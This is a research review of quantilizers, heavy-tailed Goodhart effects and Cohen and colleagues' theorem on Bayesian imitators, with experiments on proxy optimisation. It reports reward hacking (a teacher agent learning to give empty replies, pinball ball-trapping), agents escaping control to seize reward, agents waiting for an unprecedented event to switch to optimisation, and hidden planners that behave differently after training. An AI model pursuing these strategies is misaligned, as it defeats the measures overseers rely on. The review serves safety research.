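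One reply is that a well-calibrated scorer should account for its uncertainty about unfamiliar plans by giving them all roughly the average score until it has strong evidence about a particular one. That would narrow the spread of e(t) and could make the ratio fall. But the scorer would have to recognize which plans are unfamiliar, and an invented action may look much like a human one.

A proxy may also give its highest scores to behavior its designers didn't have in mind. Besides the boat race, Carey's examples include simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast walking but instead grew long legs and fell over, which gave them a high velocity. In a pinball game, an agent can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

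These examples show that such actions exist and that a search can find them. They are weaker evidence about whether an imitator would produce them by mistake. An imitator of human pinball players that sometimes presses the wrong button will rarely keep the ball trapped for a whole game, so e(t) could be tiny even though the trap scores extremely well. Another of Carey's tasks used a hopping robot's average forward lean as the proxy, and an agent trained on it leaned forward and fell over. A clumsy imitator could easily fall forward too, and a forward fall scores well, so here e(t) could be large. How dangerous a flawed proxy is for a quantilizer therefore depends on how easily an imitator could produce the overrated behavior by mistake.

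If high scores come only with serious hidden harm, a quantilizer does badly even when its base is the demonstrator's true distribution, so improving the imitator would not help. A small q selects only harmful actions, and a large q selects mostly mediocre ones. One suggested alternative is to choose among all actions that score within a few per cent of the maximum. This is riskier when the imitator makes errors, because a single invented action with an extremely high score can raise the threshold above the score of anything humans do.

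### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when an agent selects ever harder on a flawed score. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. They then ask how the average V among actions with U above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Shrinking a quantilizer's q raises this threshold.

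How selecting for high scores affects V depends on the tail of the error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. So if X is heavy-tailed, V has a sufficiently lighter tail and the two are independent, an extreme score is almost no evidence about V. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as selection gets stronger, the average V of the selected actions then returns to what it was without selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V instead grows without limit. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* therefore advises against optimizing too hard when the error is heavy-tailed, and recommends going "full speed ahead" when it is light-tailed.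 El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Limiting KL divergence doesn't prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues show that if scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, an agent can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the probability of a score above x falls as 1/x³. An agent that moves a probability of one in a thousand onto scores above 1,000 raises its average by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Moving one in a million onto scores above a million raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer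 can't make either change, because both make some outcomes at least a million times as likely as under the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer can make an outcome at most a hundred times as likely.

These theorems concern error in the reward, and they would hold even if the base distribution were exactly the demonstrator's. The selected actions would then be human actions whose proxy reward is too high.

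Heavy tails in the proxy can still affect the error share, depending on which actions have them. If human and invented actions have the same heavy-tailed error X, nearly all extreme scores in both groups come from X, and the ratio e(t)/h(t) tends to 1. Selection then neither screens out bad invented actions nor favors them, and the error share settles at d. If only the scores of invented actions are heavy-tailed, the ratio grows without limit.

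Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained on human judgments to score text. The models had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They were used to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked roughly normal, though one set of random sequences was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues then searched for the strings that the larger reward model would score highest. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. The chat model would practically never write this string, so using it in 1 per cent of outputs would raise the KL divergence from the chat model by about 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02.

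This is some evidence against the third link, since strange text did not get runaway scores even when a program searched for it. But the reward models were small, and Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings. They also measured total scores, not the errors in them, though they think light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors.

The theorems about selection assume that X and V are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say does not seem to hold in practice. They give an example in which V follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to actions with V between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. The noise has light tails and averages zero at every value of V, but hard selection still mostly picks ordinary actions with large positive noise over excellent ones. The average V of the selected actions therefore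 levels off. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favors the best of the ordinary actions. These noisy actions have the same effect as the invented actions with a wide spread in the second table.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal when their sum exceeds a high threshold m is about m·(a+c)/(a+b+2c). They assume a > b, which guarantees that the expected goal rises with m. Without that assumption it can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by about a quarter of a unit for each unit the threshold rises, even though all the tails are light.

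Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a heavy-tailed discrepancy between proxy and goal that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. In that case, hard selection drives the expected goal to its minimum. A proxy that rewards sacrificing whatever it leaves out would produce this kind of discrepancy. Invented actions are more likely than human ones to involve such sacrifices, because people who know what the proxy leaves out usually avoid them.

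### Why the ratio might fall

Most random mistakes are bad. A wrong character in a computer program usually breaks it, and a random chess move usually loses material. If the proxy tracks quality even roughly, such errors get low scores, and selection removes them. An imitator's mistakes often combine familiar elements in plausible ways, so they are not random noise, but a plausible combination can still be worse than any of its elements.

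A standard model of human choice, called Boltzmann rationality, gives a more precise reason. It assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(bU), where U is the option's utility to them and b measures how consistently they prefer better options. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes, choice is completely random at b = 0 and approaches always choosing the best option as b goes to infinity.

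The model has several justifications. *LESS is More* (2020) presents it as a consequence of Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it by assuming only that the person does satisfactorily on average, then taking the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further assumptions.

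Suppose a person has three options with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and b = 2. The weights are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, so the person takes the best option 87 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the worst 2 per cent. The best option is the most common one, which contradicts the first link, that very high-scoring actions are rare in human data. A 0.5-quantilizer built on this person's true distribution would always pick the best option, and a smaller q would not improve the result.

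The third link also fails if the imitator's errors are unrelated to utility. Suppose the imitator produces an invented action with probability 0.02, and invented actions are equally likely to have utility 0, 1 or 2. Then a third of them reach the top score, compared with 87 per cent of human actions, so errors make up 2 per cent of all actions but 0.8 per cent of top-scoring ones.

The result for the first link changes when there are many mediocre alternatives. With b = 2, one action at utility 2 and 1,000 at utility 0, the best action has a weight of 54.6 against a combined 1,000 for the others, so the person takes it only about 5 per cent of the time. In general, if N alternatives each have utility Δ below that of the best action, the chance of taking the best one is 1/(1 + N·exp(−bΔ)). With the same b and a gap of 2, 55 alternatives are enough to cut that chance to a half.

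Long plans have a similar effect. A person who takes the best of three options 87 per cent of the time at each step completes a perfect ten-step plan about 24 per cent of the time, and a perfect fifty-step plan about 0.08 per cent of the time.

Having many mediocre options makes the best action rare but doesn't make the imitator's errors score higher, so the first link can hold while the third fails. If invented actions are spread evenly over the 1,001 utilities, only 0.1 per cent of them reach the top score, against 5 per cent of human actions. Errors then make up about 0.04 per cent of top-scoring actions, a smaller share than with three options.

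The figure of 5 per cent also depends on how one counts alternatives. In a well-known objection to Luce's axiom, which *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) traces to a 1960 paper by Debreu, a traveler is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. Adding a blue bus, identical except for its color, should not make the car less popular, but the exponential rule gives each of the three a third of the trips. Similarly, if the 1,000 mediocre actions are different wordings of one dull reply, the rule makes the best action look much rarer than it is. One remedy is to model the person as choosing first among groups of similar options and then within a group. If the 1,000 wordings counted as a single option, the person would take the best action 98 per cent of the time.

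Another remedy is to give each option a starting weight. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) weights each option x by p₀(x)·exp(bU(x)), where p₀ can represent what the person would do out of habit. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) shows that in such a model, splitting an option into finer sub-options doesn't change the chance of a successful choice, because the sub-options share the original weight.

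How rare the best action is then depends on habit as well as utility. If the person's habits give that action a weight of one in a million, then with b = 2 and a gap of 2, its probability is at most 55 times higher, or about one in 18,000. So even a person who chooses quite sensibly will almost never do something good that is far from their habits.

The exponential model is a counterexample to the third link only if the proxy ranks actions roughly as the person does. A pinball player who wants an enjoyable game doesn't tend to trap the ball, however many points trapping earns, so h(t) can be close to zero at the scores that trapping produces.

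People also systematically depart from maximizing utility. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* cites Ellsberg's finding that people tend to avoid options with unknown odds even when the expected utility is higher. If the proxy measures expected utility, some of the highest-scoring actions are ones that people avoid, and the model overstates h(t).

A consistent demonstrator can help even when invented actions score higher than anything people do. Suppose that, for the person with three options, all the invented actions have a proxy utility of 3. A 0.02-quantilizer on the imitator would select only invented actions. A 0.5-quantilizer would select them at most 4 per cent of the time and otherwise take the best human action.

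## A theorem about Bayesian imitators in unprecedented situations

So far, whether an imitator's invented actions score well has depended on the task and the proxy. A theorem that Cohen and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence removes much of that dependence for one idealized kind of imitator. In new situations, this imitator always gives some probability to near-optimal behavior, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way, and more demonstrations do not remove that probability. This is the strongest formal argument that the correlation between imitator error and utility is structural.

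### The imitator and its prior

A Bayesian imitator keeps a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Each hypothesis has a starting weight, called its *prior*, and assigns a probability to every possible action. After each recorded action, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the action, so hypotheses that predict badly end up with a smaller share of the total weight. The imitator's own probability for an action is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities.

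Cohen and colleagues use the list and the prior from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The list contains every computer program that makes predictions, and a program ℓ bits long has a prior of 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the prior, which makes the preference for simple explanations precise. No computer can calculate the resulting predictions exactly, but a program can approximate them more closely the longer it runs.

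Suppose the records show a clerk filing letters. One hypothesis is that the clerk files every letter. Another is that the clerk files every letter except those in blue envelopes, which the clerk burns. If the program for the second hypothesis is 5 bits longer, that hypothesis starts with 1/32 of the first one's weight. If no blue envelope appears in the records, both hypotheses predict every recorded action equally well, so the ratio stays at 1 to 32 however many letters the clerk files. The hypothesis that the clerk burns every letter loses all its weight as soon as the clerk files one. If only the first two hypotheses have any weight when a blue envelope arrives, the imitator gives burning it a probability of 1/33, or about 3 per cent.

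The arrival of the blue envelope is an *unprecedented event*. An event is a set of histories, where a history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. The event happens when the history enters the set, and it is unprecedented if it has not happened before. One example from Cohen and colleagues is the event that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. The complexity K(E) of an event E is the length of the shortest program that recognizes it. A simple event may have nothing to do with the task.

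### The theorem step by step

In the theorem, trusted people take the first actions in one long history, and then an agent takes over for the rest of it. A utility function U gives every complete history a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an unprecedented event E occurs, and choose any target v below the best expected utility that is still achievable. Theorem 1 says that some policy has an expected utility above v, and that its KL divergence from the imitator over the whole rest of the history is at most Δ bits, where

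Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the utility function, and ξ is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The proof has five steps:

1. **An optimizer.** A program searches through policies until it finds one whose expected utility exceeds v. It judges them by the same mixture's predictions about the world. It can only compute estimates that rise towards the true value multiplied by ξ, so it needs the product vξ to know when to stop.
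2. **Twins.** For every program on the imitator's list, another program behaves identically until E happens and then runs the optimizer. This twin is on the list too, because the list contains every program. It is at most Δ bits longer than the original.
3. **The prior.** Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original.
4. **The data.** Until E happens, a twin and its original give the same probability to every recorded action. The data change both weights by the same factor, so their ratio is the same when E occurs.
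5. **The sum.** The weights of all the programs add up to one, so the weights of the twins add up to at least 2^(−Δ). All the twins now run the same optimizer, so the imitator gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizer gives it.

The optimizer's probability is thus never more than 2^Δ times the imitator's, so its KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits. An agent that maximizes U within a KL budget of Δ bits can therefore reach an expected utility above v, however careful the demonstrator is.

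The switch uses the budget only once. After a few actions that the optimizer would take and a human wouldn't, most of the weight in the mixture moves to the twins. The imitator then predicts the rest of the optimizer's behavior, so continuing uses almost none of the budget.

The same proof works for other simple programs. A program that minimizes U is only a few bits longer than one that maximizes it, so it has nearly the same guaranteed probability. The theorem thus shows that the imitator puts some probability on invented behavior at both extremes of utility, like the invented actions with a low average but a wide spread. Selection for high utility then picks out the upper extreme. The theorem doesn't show that invented behavior scores better than human behavior on average.

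### An example with thirty extra bits

Suppose the twins are 30 bits longer than their originals. Together they have at least 2^(−30) of the weight, or about one part in 1.07 billion. An imitator that simply acts on its predictions might pursue U after E no more than once in a billion such histories, but an agent with a KL budget of 30 bits can do so every time.

The bound in the 2024 preprint by Cohen and colleagues, printed as Δ divided by log 2, needs a correction of units. The proof shows that the probability ratio is at most 2^Δ, and the logarithm of that is Δ bits, or Δ × ln 2 nats. For Δ = 30, the limit is 30 bits, or 20.8 nats. With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives 43.3, which is still a valid upper bound but about twice as large as necessary. A designer who relied on it might think that a budget of 25 nats is too small for the agent to switch to the optimizer, when it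 is enough.

A quantilizer can raise the probability of unlikely plans much less than an agent with a KL budget can. If it picks one whole plan with q = 0.01, it can raise the twins' share from one in a billion to about one in ten million. For invented plans to dominate, q has to be tiny and good human plans have to be even rarer. If one human plan in a million reaches the top scores, the twins make up about 0.1 per cent of the top-scoring plans. If only one in a trillion does, the twins make up 99.9 per cent, but the quantilizer then needs a q of about one in a billion to pick only from those top-scoring plans.

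A quantilizer with a moderate q can get there through repeated selection. Suppose the optimizer's plan begins with ten steps, each of which people would take one time in eight. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 takes all ten with certainty if they rank highest. People would take all ten only once in 2^30 times, so the steps are strong evidence for the twins, and the imitator's weight on them rises from one in a billion to about a half. If the plan instead begins with something no human would do, the quantilizer can raise the probability of that step only eightfold, from one in a billion, so it will almost certainly never take it. An agent with a KL budget doesn't have this limit, because it can use the whole budget on one action.

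Thirty bits is also a very small program, less than four characters of ordinary text. Longer programs make the guarantee much weaker:

| Extra length Δ | Ordinary text | Twins' guaranteed weight | KL divergence | Actions needed at 0.01 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 4 characters | 10^(−9) | 20.8 nats | about 2,100 |
| 100 bits | 13 characters | 10^(−30) | 69 nats | about 6,900 |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 10^(−301) | 693 nats | about 69,000 |
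| 10,000 bits | 1,250 characters | 10^(−3010) | 6,931 nats | about 690,000 |

Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small, but a tree search and Bayes' rule would probably take hundreds of characters in an ordinary programming language. A program that models people may already contain some of this code, since people plan too, and a twin that reused it would be shorter. Still, a lifetime limit of 20 nats is probably too small for the theorem to guarantee the agent anything. The last column shows where the theorem can guarantee more. A penalty of 0.01 nats per action looks strict, but over a million actions it adds up to 10,000 nats, enough for a program of about 1,800 characters.

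### Why more data does not help much

Unlike most errors in estimating rare actions, the twins' share of the weight does not shrink as the records grow, because the proof never uses the number of demonstrations. More data help only indirectly, by including more of the simple events, which can then no longer trigger the twins. Cohen and colleagues compare this with a human life. The simplest thing that happened to someone for the first time last month is probably more complicated than the simplest thing that first happened to them in their second month of life.

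By Proposition 2, this improvement is extremely slow. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come after time t grows more slowly in t than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls below even log log t.

The proof uses the event that the history is exactly T steps long. This happens only once, and a program that recognizes it needs little more than a description of T. Some enormous numbers, such as a trillion or ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a later step that is easy to describe. Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin proved in 1970 that the complexity of the simplest number above t grows at the rate given in the proposition.

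An agent can exploit this just by waiting. KL divergence adds up over time, so an agent that copies the imitator exactly until E happens uses none of its KL budget before then and can use all of it on the switch. This works as long as the utility function doesn't reward acting urgently.

The proposition puts no limit on the wait. After step one trillion, the next power of ten is nine trillion steps away, and an agent with a limited lifetime may never get there. Cohen and colleagues offer a more practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets. This is good evidence that new situations keep arising, but weaker evidence about whether a trained model would leave room for reward-seeking behavior in them.

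The third term of Δ also depends on the amount of data, which weakens the claim that only the events matter. The probability ξ shrinks as the history gets longer, and the optimizer needs a description of vξ, though a rough one is enough because v can be any number just below the optimum. If the history has a probability of 2 to the power of minus one trillion, stating that exponent takes about fifty bits. This term therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the history's length, which is slow but faster than the complexity of the simplest event to come grows.

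### Two policies close to the imitator can be far from each other

A KL budget keeps the agent close to the imitator, and training keeps the imitator close to the demonstrator. Proposition 1 shows that the agent can still be infinitely far from the demonstrator, however small the other two divergences are. As in the example with five actions, this can happen because of a single action that the imitator sometimes takes and the demonstrator never does. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a button, and the imitator presses it one time in a thousand. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. With a budget of 7 nats, an agent could press the button every time.

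Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would not fix this. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on this distance raises the probability only of optimal actions. With a limit of 0.01, the agent can take the best action 1 per cent of the time, even if its base distribution is the demonstrator's own and the demonstrator never takes that action. KL divergence is safer because an agent with a finite KL budget, like a quantilizer, never takes an action that has zero probability under its base distribution. But a Bayesian imitator with a broad prior gives almost every action a nonzero probability.

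### The idealized learner and the simple utility function

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm. They defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its failure should worry people who build increasingly careful systems. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, likewise treat priors that favor short programs as an idealization of the simplicity bias that researchers have found in large neural networks.

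However, a bias towards simplicity is not enough for the proof to apply to a neural network. The proof requires a weighted list that contains every program and never drops one that fits the data. Training a network produces a single set of parameters, which could give reward-seeking behavior less weight than 2^(−Δ) or much more. The prior also ignores how long a program takes to run. The twins' optimizer searches through all possible policies, which may take an astronomical amount of computation, while a network uses a fixed amount for each action. A real imitator can therefore contain only weaker optimizers, although those might still find a flaw in a proxy.

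The theorem also requires a utility function with a short description. When the agent observes its reward at every step, the case Cohen and colleagues have in mind, U only has to add up the rewards, so K(U) is tiny however complicated the process that generates them. A quantilizer may instead rank actions by a proxy that never appears in the history. If that proxy is a neural network with billions of parameters, the program for U may be billions of bits long, making the bound useless. Some simple behavior may still score near the top of the complicated proxy, in which case the proof applies with a program for that behavior in place of the optimizer. The language-model experiment in the same paper produced a case of this kind, but its developers say it did not test whether high reward makes behavior simple.

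The claim that near-optimal behavior is harmful needs a separate assumption. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward forever by escaping human control and setting the reward itself. If such strategies are the only way to come close to the maximum, a KL budget above Δ allows a catastrophe. If ordinary good work also comes close, the theorem shows only that the agent need not behave like a human.

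### Extrapolating reward and extrapolating behavior

In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader objected that someone who can reasonably extrapolate from past rewards to future ones can probably also extrapolate from past normal behavior to what would be normal in a new situation. Reinforcement learning sometimes can't extrapolate, but the reader saw no clear reason why staying close to an imitator should be more limited. The reader added that normal behavior isn't necessarily safe.

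Another reader replied that reward may generalize further than behavior. People can confidently give a high reward for winning a chess game, arriving somewhere safely or curing malaria, even if they wouldn't take the same steps themselves. On this view, an AI has a lot of room to reach normal goals by unusual means. That is a reason to want some departure from human behavior, but it also means that an agent can predict what earns reward in situations where the imitator can no longer predict what a person would do.

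The theorem doesn't assume that reward generalizes better than behavior. The same mixture predicts both, so it also contains hypotheses in which rewards are assigned differently after E. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so a one-in-a-billion chance that the rewards have changed alters expected utility by at most one billionth, and the agent can ignore it. But even if the mixture extrapolates normal behavior well and gives only a one-in-a-billion chance that a human would now start seeking reward, an agent with a 30-bit budget can seek reward with certainty.

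Ebtekar and Cohen propose an agent for which small doubts about reward matter. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has much more to lose than to gain from anything new. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. A hypothesis that predicts −L forever after E, and takes 30 extra bits to describe, lowers the expected value that far if L is a little over 2 billion. They prove that the agent's optimizing policy never triggers a simple unprecedented event before a mentor has done so.

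They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its best mentor almost all the time, but this guarantee takes longer to apply as L grows. One term in their bound on the agent's shortfall after T steps is 6(L+1)²T^(2/3). With L at 2 billion, the bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds about 10^58. This is a worst-case bound, so the agent might learn much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

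### An imitator that nobody optimizes against

Cohen and Hutter, two of the theorem's four authors, also argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that imitators are probably safe when no optimizer is acting on them. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be very easy to tell apart from a human, but training pushes an advanced imitator to be hard to tell apart from one.

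Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments for the opposite view. One, from David Krueger, is close to the theorem. Krueger argues that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on the first. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to explain all its data, and no human has ever pursued a goal optimally in the sense of taking over the world to make sure of achieving it. They say a model that predicts human actions in most contexts and optimal ones in a few special contexts would be "curiously cumbersome".

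Every twin in the theorem is a cumbersome model of this kind. It fits the data as well as its original, so the data can't rule it out, but its extra length reduces its weight by a factor of up to 2^Δ. The two papers are therefore compatible. An imitator that only samples from its predictions will rarely act on hypotheses with so little weight, while an agent that searches for high utility within a KL budget can seek them out. Cohen and Hutter also contrast imitators with reinforcement learners and long-term planners, and recommend that regulators treat them differently. But the theorem gives a minimum for the twins' weight and no maximum, so it can't by itself show that plain imitation is safe.

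In an online discussion of an earlier version, a critic accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. The critic argued that humans may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, so there are no data on what a person would do with that much power. The critic thought imitators were safe mainly because they would not be very powerful. Another participant replied that people usually gain power gradually and few want total control, so a good imitator would not get near that situation. Sudden enormous power is a practical example of an unprecedented event, where the imitator's prediction depends almost entirely on how it extrapolates.

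Another of the six arguments is that a network might contain a hidden planner that imitates people during training and pursues its own goals afterwards. This planner resembles a twin whose event is the end of training. Cohen and Hutter point out that during training such a planner only approves the imitation, which a constant could do equally well. They expect training to gradually remove the planner, or to reuse its parameters for something that improves predictions. They admit this is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture. If they are right, the theorem also describes real imitators less well, because ordinary training would gradually remove the unused branches that Solomonoff induction keeps forever.

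## Experiments that optimize a proxy against a learned imitator

The theorem covers only an idealized imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model as the imitator.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues (2024) used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model they described as nearly state of the art. The base version only predicts text. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a small model called DistilBERT rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The rating is only a proxy for good teaching, though a cheerful student is often a sign of it.

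The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode, measured from Mixtral's predictions of what the teacher would write. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty, which developers of chat models use more often. The penalty became too small to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to constrain it stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built the budget into the agent's network as a hard limit. The network sets how much of the remaining budget to use on each token.

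With 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The simulated student's replies became empty too, and DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. This is a low rating, but rewards add up over the episode, and empty replies leave room for more exchanges. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, an episode has room for a little over six exchanges and earns about 5.8. If an empty exchange takes 8 tokens, the episode has room for 32 and earns 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

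The agent used most of its budget early. The first empty replies are unlikely under Mixtral, so they use up much of the budget. But Mixtral continues patterns, and once a transcript contains several empty replies it predicts more of them, so staying silent uses almost none. The optimizer in the theorem also uses its budget mainly to switch and needs very little afterwards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to use single spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

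Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halves the average divergence allowed per token, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence over an episode instead of the divergence per token.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the less optimized teacher each time:

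| Pair of teachers | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral alone against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral alone against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The percentages reflect the opinions of one language model, but few people would want a teacher who doesn't answer. The experiment was also small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because that agent learned to earn much less reward than the others, so the results describe only runs in which optimization succeeded.

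### Does Mixtral overrate silence?

The experiment shows that an agent can become silent while staying close to Mixtral. This could happen even if Mixtral gave silent teachers exactly their true frequency, in which case it would have made no error. The experiment supports the second link, that relative error is largest on rare actions, only if silence is more likely under Mixtral than in the text that Mixtral imitates.

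Cohen and colleagues argue that it is. If an agent always stays silent and is at most 10 nats away from Mixtral, then Mixtral must stay silent in at least one in e^10, or about 22,026, conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They therefore guess that the agent is more than 10 nats away from the source of the training data.

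The calculation is exact only for an agent that is always silent, and the 10-nat agent wasn't. An agent that is silent in nine episodes out of ten can stay within 10 nats of a source where silent teachers appear once in about 96,000 conversations. If the agent is silent in only half its episodes, silent teachers can be as rare as one in two billion. The 20-nat agent was silent more reliably, but e^20 is about 485 million, and it would not be surprising if one conversation in 485 million had a silent teacher. So the argument makes an error in Mixtral plausible, but to establish it, silent teachers would have to be much rarer in human conversations than one in 22,000.

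Cohen and colleagues judged how often teachers are silent by what seemed plausible to them, without counting silences in a collection of conversations. A language model's training text may include worksheets with blank lines, or transcripts with missing speech. If so, Mixtral could predict that text accurately and still be wrong about teachers. A more accurate model of the same text would then have the same fault, and only different training data would remove it.

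Silence's high score also depends on the simulated student. A real student would probably ask whether the teacher was still there, or leave. Mixtral's student accepted the silence, so the strategy may have needed two imitation errors to score well, one about the teacher and one about the student. In a quantilizer that ranks plans by their predicted results, the second error would count as an error in the proxy, because it changes how well a plan scores.

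The experiment bears most directly on the third link, that the imitator's errors are high-scoring more often than human actions are. The agent found very rewarding behavior that Mixtral probably produces more readily than people do. The first link would require silent teachers to be rare, which is again an assumption.

Selection was also far stronger than a moderate quantilizer would apply. For a quantilizer that chooses whole transcripts, 10 nats corresponds to a q of 1 in 22,026. If Mixtral wrote transcripts with a silent teacher exactly that often, a 0.01-quantilizer could raise their frequency at most a hundredfold, to less than 0.5% of its transcripts.

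### Ranking human records before imitating them

Carey tested something closer to a literal quantilizer, using human demonstrations on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy and a separate true score. In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and should reach a finish line on the right as quickly as possible. The proxy is how far right the car is at each step, and an agent trained on it stays on the right-hand hill without finishing. In the hopping-robot task, the true score rewards staying up and moving forward, while the proxy is the average forward lean. In pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true score subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers.

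One player recorded 901 episodes of Mountain Car. The pinball task used 380 episodes from a public collection of people playing Atari games. Two players recorded the hopper episodes in about four hours. Carey gives the hopper total as 3,835, but the two players' counts add up to 3,735.

The method was to sort the human episodes by proxy score, keep the top fraction q, and train an imitator on those alone. The fraction that remains can be very small:

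| Task | Human episodes | Left at q = 0.5 | Left at q = 0.01 | Quantilizers against plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | about 450 | 9 | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | about 1,918 | 38 | much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 190 | 4 | somewhat worse |

In all three tasks, the quantilizers had a better true score than a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the proxy. That agent got a high proxy score each time by gaming the proxy. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopper, at q = 0.01. That value is outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 given in the methods text, although the results chart includes both 0.1 and 0.01.

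In the human hopper episodes, leaning forward at the ankle correlates with doing well. The proxy fails only beyond the range of human behavior, when an agent leans so far that it falls over. Selecting human episodes by the proxy therefore picked good ones. This is mild evidence against the first link for this task, because good episodes were common enough in four hours of play for the top 1 per cent to be useful.

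The quantilizer's theoretical guarantee applies to only one of the three tasks, Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward can never be positive there. Yet the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on Pinball. Carey suggests that, in general, practice may fall short of theory because the agent has only samples from the human distribution and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer.

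These experiments do not involve the third link. Carey ranked recorded episodes of human play and then trained the imitator. The imitator could still invent an action, but the action's proxy score did not affect whether it appeared. A quantilizer built on an imitator would instead sample from the imitator first and then rank the samples.

However, filtering first doesn't give a better worst case. Joshi, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the total probability of invented actions that is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so keeping only a fraction q of the records multiplies the bound by 1/q. Ranking after imitation can also multiply the share of errors by at most 1/q, but it does harm only when invented actions score well. Filtering first leaves the imitator with less data regardless of how its errors score. With four pinball games to learn from, the loss of data may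 be the more serious problem.

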